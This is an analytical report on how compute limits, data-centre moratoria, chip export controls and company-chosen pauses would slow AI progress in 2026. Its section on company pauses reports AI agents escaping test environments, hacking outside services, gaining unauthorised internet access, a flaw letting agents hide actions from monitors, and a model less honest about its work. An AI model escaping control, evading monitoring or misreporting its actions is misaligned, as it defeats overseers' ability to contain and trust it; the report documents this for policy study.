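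Most of this rests on judgment. The modellers used the speed at which AI has moved through the human range on other measures to estimate how fast AI taste improves, and they say many of their parameters are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids the problem by not treating taste as a separate skill, so it can't be used to estimate how a limit would affect the takeoff period.

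### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues collect several of the companies' own figures, which show AI doing much more of the work. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The amount of code merged per engineer per day at the company rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

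None of these figures measures how much faster research as a whole has become. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, and progress does not rise in proportion to the amount of code written. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* calculates that eight times the code makes a researcher only about 2.8 times as productive. The σ in that title concerns coding and other research work, not labour and compute. OpenAI's figure describes an input, and under a compute limit those chips would have to be taken from experiments or some other use.

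METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace is closer to what matters here. But a faster pace can level off. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This is the relevant test for a compute limit, and it holds when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

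return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better methods

They put the first factor at 1, because methods and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and use the capabilities index to estimate the third at 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra index point raises research effort by at least 15%. A fourfold productivity gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 is about 9% per point, so the feedback is below the 15% needed.

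This result could easily change in either direction. Using METR's 2.8-fold figure would lower the 9% to less than 7%. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the gain by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI by an exponent of 0.15 to 0.3. Even with an exponent of 0.3, about half of all research spending would have to go to running AI before the feedback reached the threshold. They think the true share is still low, though the exponent comes from a 2023 study.

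On the other hand, the 9% is an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold. The threshold could also fall to 7% if methods improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guessed, while inputs triple, because the return to research would then be about 2.1.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) independently derives a similar threshold and finds that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing it. Capability can rise quickly below the threshold because companies keep adding chips, and a self-sustaining loop can take a while to show if new models reach researchers slowly.

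A METR experiment gives more direct evidence that extra AI labour runs into limits. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The experiment covered only one optimisation task, and the agents' progress curve comes from a single run. Still, the result is consistent with the possibility that AI produces a short burst of progress by using up the easy improvements. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

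### How the readings change the delay

These estimates can be applied to the earlier example of a freeze on all compute, which starts from a 16-hour horizon. Feedback from AI research cancels part of the rising difficulty of finding ideas. At 9% per index point it cancels about 59%, and at the threshold it cancels all of it. With β at 0.5, the waits are:

| Gain in research effort per index point | Work-month arrives after | Work-year arrives after |
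|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 years | 33 years |
| 9% | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 15% (threshold) | 2.4 years | 4.9 years |
| 20% | 1.9 years | 3.2 years |

If β is 1, the first two waits for a work-month become 15 and 4.7 years. Without a freeze, these milestones would take 14 and 28 months. Subtracting those times from the waits understates the delay in the lower rows, because strong feedback would also speed up an unrestricted developer.

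The table assumes a constant gain per point. If labour and compute are complements, the gain shrinks as AI labour outgrows the fixed supply of experiments, and the waits get closer to those in the top row. If they are close substitutes, the gain can persist. The disagreement over σ therefore matters more for the work-year than for the work-month, because a developer might reach the work-month before experiments become the main constraint.

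Estimates differ less under milder limits. When compute growth only halved, the earlier estimates of the wait for a work-month ranged from 18 to 27 months. If AI labour kept methods improving despite the slowdown, the wait would be about 18 months, and self-sustaining feedback could shorten it further.

Cunningham and colleagues also think an acceleration is more likely to come first in easily checked work such as software, which these milestones mostly measure, than across the wider economy. If so, the Automated Coder could arrive with little delay under the same limit, while AI that surpasses top experts in most fields could take much longer.

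A rule that restricts the use of AI in research would weaken the feedback directly. In the example, removing a 15% gain during a freeze would add about three years to the wait for a work-month. Waiting periods on new models could have a similar but weaker effect if they apply to use inside the company as well as to public release.

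## Limits on chips, power and data centres

The scarcer compute becomes, the more AI labour has to make up for it. New compute requires money, chips, electricity and a building, and the scarcest of these limits how fast compute can grow. A public rule therefore slows growth only if it makes one input scarcer than the current bottleneck. If a company can get chips for only five new data centres, a rule that cuts its building permits from ten to six doesn't reduce the number it can equip.

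### Why larger projects take longer

Epoch AI gives two reasons why compute growth may slow even if no government acts. First, investors don't know what larger models will earn, so they prefer to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before they pay for more. Second, the lead time, from planning a project to deploying its model, grows with each stage. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but progressively larger projects need their own data centre, then their own power plant, and eventually new chip factories.

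| Main constraint | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

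Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, but it can still involve a five-year slip if each round of investment depends on the results of the one before, because the delays accumulate. If each round multiplies compute by 2.2, each takes about four months longer than the last, so five rounds add 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, or five years in total.

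The result is sensitive to the extra wait per tenfold increase. Epoch AI's essay also mentions a wait of eight months and treats four months as plausible. On the same schedule, these waits would cause delays of about 3.4 and 1.7 years.

Developers can also shorten the waits. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. A company can apply for permits before it has the funding, and it can open a large site one building at a time. Some projects take longer, such as Meta's Hyperion cluster, which has a lead time of four to five years. Investors might also stop waiting for results if they became better at predicting revenue from benchmark scores.

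OpenAI's spending does not yet show the predicted slowdown. The company was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025. Growth of 2.2-fold a year would have raised that to about $29 billion by mid-2026, but OpenAI committed about $50 billion for 2026. The argument could still be right, because the longest waits are for new chip factories, and those waits arise at several times this level of spending.

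Training runs could keep growing for a while even if growth in total compute slowed. Epoch AI expected developers to sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their compute. The earlier estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 suggests there was room to do this. If R&D compute grew 2.2-fold a year and final runs grew fivefold, their share would reach about half in two years. After that, little room would remain, and experiments would already have lost much of their share.

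### Chips and electricity

Chip supply appears to be tight. In November 2026 the United States issued rules that restrict some of Nvidia's foreign sales, and the investment bank Jefferies forecast that they might cost the company $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rules would not reduce total revenue because so many customers were already waiting for its newest chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress had an obvious reason to reassure investors, but if she is right, production limits how many of these chips the world installs. Production is slow to increase because even a factory upgrade takes about two years.

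Power is harder to judge because requests for it far overstate what developers will build. In Texas, large users have asked the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), for 474 gigawatts (GW), about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record peak demand is 91 GW, as POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports. The head of the state's utility commission expects much of the requested load never to come. One planned data centre may appear in the queue several times, so a 2025 state law makes applicants disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas.

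A more useful figure is the 66.4 GW, across 204 projects, that ERCOT conditionally put in its top tier in September. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, which reports both totals, ERCOT excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 GW from its first group study. Even the top tier is more than a hundred times the capacity of the six buildings in place by September 2026 at the Abilene, Texas, campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI's Stargate project. Epoch AI puts those six buildings, of a planned eight, at 618 megawatts (MW), as Kern (2026) notes in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*.

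Developers have proposed plenty of sites, but getting power to them is difficult. Part of the delay is administrative. ERCOT needs a technical model of how each large site will behave on the grid. By August it had reviewed 290 of these models and found only about 18% acceptable on first review.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to join the Texas grid and told regulators to stop connecting them until the audit was complete. He cited affordable energy, a reliable grid and water supplies as reasons, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026).

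ERCOT stopped giving final approval to data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. ERCOT (2026) counted 17 sites due by the end of the year that had finished every step except final approval. Their combined peak demand over five years is 6.6 GW, more than ten times the capacity of the six Abilene buildings, although some may be cryptocurrency mines.

The pause has large gaps:

- Sites of 25 to 75 MW can still connect. In April there were 157 of these in the process, with a total of about 8.8 GW, which is more than the 17 large sites.
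- Factories and other large users that are not data centres can still get approval.
- About 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's grid, and data centres there may escape the order. So may sites that run entirely on their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

To protect later projects from the delay, ERCOT also asked for permission to keep up to 23 large sites, totalling 8.8 GW, in its grid-stability studies while the audit continued. Developers expected to switch these sites on in the first half of 2027, and without the exception the sites would have missed those dates because of paperwork alone.

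Abbott added a second pause on 21 September, on environmental permits for data centres. The state's environmental agency resumed normal reviews eight weeks later, on 16 November, before the audit was complete, and the first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. The grid pause seems to have continued, as National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the utility commission meets to discuss them on 17 December. If the commission ends the grid pause that day, the pause will have lasted four and a half months.

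It may last longer under a new governor. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January, as KEDT reports in *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). But she has said she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

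Developers with their own electricity are going ahead. Kern finds that the Texas projects under construction generally have a power source and a committed customer. Chevron, for example, is building a plant to supply Microsoft without using the grid. In August, *Texas Data Center Review Delays Batch Zero*, by the energy lawyers Lahoti and Suazo (2026), observed that developers were asking how much grid power they needed as well as whether they could connect. Companies that can afford generators will lose less time than those that can't, and the leading AI developers and their suppliers are among the best funded. Epoch AI estimates that a very large private plant still takes two to three years.

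### Moratoria in other places

On 14 July, before Texas acted, Governor Kathy Hochul stopped New York's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for data centres of 50 MW or more while officials study their effects. She expects the study to take about a year. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) gives the details. Projects may continue if their application was complete by that date or if they need only local approval. The order also exempts data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, medicine, education or certain research. It could affect at most nearly 12 GW, the amount data centres had requested from the state's grid by May.

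New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, with a threshold of 20 MW, but Hochul had not signed it by August. Supporters were still campaigning for stricter legislation in December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

Several other states may follow in 2027. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause new large projects on her first day, and legislators are considering an 18-month moratorium, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). A pause on new projects might not affect Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus in the state for Oracle and OpenAI. Arizona's Democrats, who now control the state government, plan to take up a moratorium in January. More than 100 data centres are in development there, as Boan reports in *Arizona Democrats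 call for data center moratorium in 2027*. In Colorado, at least 18 cities and towns already have moratoria, and one legislator is drafting a statewide ban on new "hyperscale" centres until the state has comprehensive rules, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026).

Not everyone who supports regulating data centres supports a moratorium on building them. Washington State's governor, Bob Ferguson, backs tighter rules, while environmental-justice groups want construction to stop (Sundberg, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*, 2026). In their autumn session, Illinois legislators couldn't agree even on a bill about water, energy and transparency (CBS News, *Data center inaction*, 2026).

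The proposal with the widest reach is the federal Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI. The definition in the text published by Sanders's office covers facilities that develop or run AI at scale, as well as those above 20 MW that have liquid cooling or very power-dense server racks. Because the ban includes upgrades, companies couldn't get around it by putting newer chips into existing data centres.

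| Place | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers | Capacity or projects affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Grid pause apparently still in force | Data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more | 6.6 GW needing only final approval |
| New York | In force since July | Data centres of 50 MW or more that need state environmental permits | At most about 12 GW of requests |
| New Mexico | Promised for January | New large data centres | Not yet clear |
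| Arizona | Planned for the 2027 session | New data centres | More than 100 in development |
| Colorado | Statewide bill in draft; at least 18 local moratoria | New hyperscale data centres | Not yet clear |
| United States | Bill before Congress | Construction and upgrading of AI data centres | All new US capacity |

In March, the Associated Press judged that the bill was unlikely to advance (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Its chances improved somewhat in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. A group of current and incoming House members then urged Congress to pass it, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). But only some Democrats publicly support the bill, and President Trump's administration wants more data centres, so a veto seems likely if it passes.

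### Why the motives matter

Most of these measures have little to do with AI safety. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counts almost 400 new bills on data centres in twelve months and links the surge to concerns about environmental damage and quality of life, and to a wider backlash against AI. Only about 11% of the bills in the 2026 sessions offered developers new or larger incentives, down from 32% in Bernard's earlier count. In New York, the main stated concern is that households might have to pay for grid upgrades.

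The federal bill is an exception. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's office, presents it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity", but the bill's conditions for ending the moratorium also cover utility costs, the climate and jobs.

The motive for a pause affects how it ends. If the objection is to electricity bills, a developer can answer it by paying for grid upgrades or building a power plant, and then use as much compute as it likes. This does not make the resulting models safer. There is also no reason for such a pause to treat a frontier training run differently from video streaming, so it may hold up a lot of computing unrelated to frontier AI.

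### How much compute a building limit removes

No one has yet counted how many projects have moved because of these pauses. Critics of New York's order predict that it will drive investment to other states, according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). That is plausible while only a few states have pauses, especially if chips are the scarcer input, because a developer that can't use its chips in New York can install them elsewhere. Moving gets harder as more states adopt pauses, and Texas matters most because it is the country's fastest-growing data-centre market.

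The delay in compute depends on the share of planned capacity that a developer can't replace. If its compute triples every year, losing a tenth of the planned total sets it back about five weeks, and losing a third sets it back about four and a half months. The proportional rule can convert this into a delay in capability. That delay would usually be modest for a state moratorium that lets most projects continue elsewhere.

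A national moratorium could have a much larger effect. After a year, a developer that built only in the United States would have a third of its planned compute and be a year behind, and the gap would still be growing. It could build or rent data centres abroad instead, but the Sanders bill would also ban exports of AI chips to some countries, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Existing US data centres would keep running, so the result would resemble the freeze described earlier.

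### How chip export controls work

Export controls limit who can buy chips. Since 2022, the United States has required sellers to get a licence before exporting advanced AI chips to China. At first, officials refused applications by default. In January 2026, they began to judge applications for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest family.

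The licences cap sales to China and Macau at half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use, and these sales may not reduce the production capacity available to American buyers. The Chinese customer must follow export-compliance procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Chips that pass through the United States on the way also incur a 25% tariff.

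In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Washington had already approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The main obstacle by then was apparently the Chinese government, which restricts imports because it wants companies to use Chinese chips. Republic World reports in *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* that several large internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 are held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

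The H200 does about as much arithmetic per second as the older H100. If 10,000 H200s ran for two months at 30% of peak speed, they would perform roughly 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, near the bottom of the range that developers used for frontier models in 2025. All 600,000 would perform close to 10^27 FLOP in the same time. The chips in Hong Kong could therefore make a large difference to what Chinese developers can train.

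Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Kress said the company was no longer shipping them, but did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

### Access without ownership

A company can train a model on chips that it doesn't own or that are in another country. Each approved Chinese buyer could reportedly get up to 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Chinese developers can also rent chips in foreign data centres.

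On 16 November the United States moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, The Straits Times reports in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Such a rule is harder to enforce than a ban on shipments. An inspector can count chips in a warehouse, but needs information from the data centre's operator to find out who is renting them, and a customer may work through a company registered in a third country.

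### What the gap between US and Chinese models can show

Export controls look like a natural experiment on compute limits, because Chinese developers lost access to chips that others could still buy. If Chinese models fell further behind after 2022, the size of the change might show how much compute matters. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a similar comparison, because many of their developers have less compute than the leading American companies.

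At the growth rates used earlier, fourfold a year for training compute and 3.5-fold for methods, effective compute at the frontier grows 14-fold a year. A developer three months behind the leader would then have about half of the leader's effective compute. A developer six months behind would have about a quarter, and one twelve months behind would have a fourteenth.

A short lag behind the leader could mean that a Chinese developer has plenty of compute, or that it has little and uses it well. A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods should be about ten months behind. If its methods were twice as efficient as the leader's, it would be only seven months behind.

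Chinese developers may also have had more compute than an estimate based on sales figures would include. Some could have stockpiled chips before the controls took effect, bought smuggled ones or rented capacity abroad. Anyone who ignored these sources would overestimate how short of compute the developers were, and might wrongly conclude from a small lag that compute hardly matters. The controls also gave companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese-made chips, which makes their total compute even harder to estimate.

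Distillation can also shorten a Chinese developer's lag, but it would not help in the same way if a limit applied to everyone. A restricted follower's lag therefore probably understates how much the same restriction would slow progress at the frontier.

The true gap could also be larger than measured, because most comparisons leave out unreleased American models and rely on benchmarks that developers can tune their models for.

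Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are both Chinese and open-weight, so the comparison of open-weight models overlaps with the comparison of Chinese models and is not a separate test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is also open-weight, but it is weaker than the company's best models because OpenAI chose to release a small model, not because it lacked chips.

Beijing's import policy also makes it harder to judge the effect of American chip controls in 2026. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that China had largely refused H200 deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA. If Chinese models now fall behind, the cause could be American controls, Chinese ones or both.

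Even a reliable estimate of China's lag would not measure the effect of export controls on the world's best models. If Nvidia has a long queue of customers, a chip it can't sell to a Chinese company goes to another buyer, quite possibly an American developer. In that case, the controls change who has the compute more than how much there is, and may slightly speed up the leading developers. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are different because no developer can use them while they stay in storage.

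## Pauses and delays that AI companies have chosen

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose several times to hold back work that they already had the compute to do. Most of these pauses lasted between eleven days and about six weeks, and none stopped all of the company's research. Chip shortages, moratoria and export controls, by contrast, limit how much compute a company can get.

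### How a safety framework is meant to stop scaling

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling increasingly dangerous models. The company names a capability that could cause severe harm and tests its models for it. If a model reaches that capability threshold and the required safeguards aren't in place, the company stops training or releasing the model until they are. Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold doesn't depend on the size of the training run, so a small model trained with better methods can also reach it.

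Under OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks if it can do either of two things, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI must then guard against both misuse by people and harmful actions that the model takes without permission. Some of the safeguards apply during development, because a model in training may have access to tools and networks and could take such actions before release.

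On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased Astra model might be at the Critical level. It told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also required its strictest security for all training and testing of Astra, and held back any work that didn't yet meet that standard. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient. It began the release two days later. The framework therefore delayed this model by only weeks.

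The company itself writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can change the policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August because its models were approaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

Some thresholds are also hard to measure, such as the one in Anthropic's policy for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on this subject and did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusions. The risk report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

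In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, which put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought by November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. If a pause depends on a number this uncertain, the company has a lot of freedom to decide when the pause begins.

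### From the 2023 letter to conditional pledges

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

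No leading developer stopped in response, and no government imposed a moratorium. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but OpenAI kept working on GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

Later in 2023, companies began to promise pauses that depended on what their models could do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September, committed the company to pause scaling if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December, ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards.

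In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unconditional pledge to hold back dangerous models. It will now hold one back only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others went ahead with weaker safeguards.

A reader's comment on a fictional scenario, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, describes how the new rule might work if Anthropic had a two-month lead when some of its safeguards failed. Anthropic would have to delay development until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it had used up its lead. On this reading, the longest pause the policy requires is about as long as the company's lead, which in a close race could be a few weeks or nothing.

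By July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies had published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures by 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff contributed 533, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. People in their positions can order a pause, which few signatories of the 2023 letter could do. But a staff statement does not bind an employer, and the first pauses that followed had a more immediate cause.

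### What stopped in 2026

| Dates in 2026 | What the company stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | 2 weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller runs and safety tests | Up to about 5½ weeks |
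| 7 August – 3 September | OpenAI: release of Astra, and Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met the standard | About 4 weeks |
| Around August | Anthropic: training in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Other training | Several weeks |
| 20 September – 1 October | OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests, in which AI agents tried to escape | 11 days |
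| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Plans for further training of the same base model | Permanent for this version |
| November – January 2027 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Other research and existing products | At least 6 weeks |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | Until it detects misuse better |

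OpenAI's two-week pause followed an incident in July, when its models broke out of a controlled test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using internet tools. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume, and used the two weeks to isolate its training environments and extend its monitoring.

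The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while OpenAI looked for better evidence that its models would behave. The table's upper limit of five and a half weeks assumes this hold began on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. On 1 September, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Astra played no part in the attack, so OpenAI had not placed the models responsible at the Critical level, the highest threshold in its framework. That threshold therefore did not trigger the two-week pause. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run that used tools.

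Anthropic's pause had a similar cause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that it followed two incidents disclosed in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The public learned of both pauses from the companies themselves, and outsiders could not see how much training had stopped.

OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

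The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had some access to OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses in separate reviews, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this by late October.

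OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra resembled a failed quality check more than a pause. The model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which measure how well a model follows human intentions. It was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to reporting quoted by thezvi. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two leading models on the capabilities index, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not keep OpenAI from the frontier for long.

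Anthropic's delay of pretraining is different because no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers should slow down enough to handle it safely. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the new model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before new frontier models can help with capability research.

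*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to safety work. Separately, Anthropic will keep new frontier models from general release until it is better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

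### What a six-week delay costs

If all progress at a company stopped for six weeks, the loss would be simple to calculate. Six weeks is about 1.38 months. With a doubling time of four months, the time horizon would otherwise have grown by this factor:

2^(1.38/4) ≈ 1.27

A developer whose best model had a 16-hour horizon would therefore have reached about 20 hours without the delay. On the capabilities index, at 15 points a year, the loss is 15 × 6/52, or about 1.7 points. The same calculation gives these losses for stops of other lengths:

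| Length of a complete stop | Lost growth in time horizon | Lost points on the capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September) | 1.06x | 0.5 |
| 2 weeks (OpenAI, summer) | 1.08x | 0.6 |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic, November–January) | 1.27x | 1.7 |
| 6 months (the 2023 letter, at today's pace) | 2.8x | 7.5 |

The true loss may be smaller because none of the companies stopped all work. Anthropic delayed one stage of one model, and its researchers could use the chips for experiments or for reinforcement learning on already pretrained models. If the delay slowed the company's progress by a third for six weeks, the loss would equal a complete stop of two weeks.

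Delaying a training run can also produce a better model. At the growth rates used earlier, effective compute grows by about 36% in six weeks, so the model that Anthropic starts in January should be somewhat stronger than the one it would have started in November. If the company then starts the following model on its original schedule, most of the loss from the delay disappears.

However, a six-week pause may set Anthropic back more than the general trend suggests. METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace rests on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Scores on that version have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, a complete six-week stop would now forgo about 3.3 points, or a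 factor of about 1.6 in time horizon.

Delaying a model also delays the help it can give in developing its successor. If the new model would make research 20% faster, getting it six weeks late loses another 1.2 weeks' worth of research. These later losses shrink with each generation if feedback from AI research is below the self-sustaining threshold. Above that threshold they grow, so a short delay now could lead to a much longer one later.

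Some measures continue to slow research after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If that inference made up half of the company's R&D compute, monitoring would set OpenAI back by about four and a half weeks of compute growth, assuming compute triples each year. That is longer than its summer and September pauses combined. Moving staff also has a lasting effect. If Anthropic's capability teams had 1,000 people, losing 100 of them would reduce research input by about 3.5%, assuming labour has a weight of one third. This would amount to nearly two weeks of lost research over a year.

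Anthropic's delay most plausibly leads to a loss well below 1.27, because the company kept most of its research going and can catch up on the delayed stage. A larger loss is plausible only if the delay lasts beyond January or feedback is already close to self-sustaining.

### Whether progress slowed in 2026

The available measures do not show a slowdown in 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the same data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, which would still be an acceleration. METR suggests that the estimates differ because Anthropic's older scores may be too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks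 than its competitors' models.

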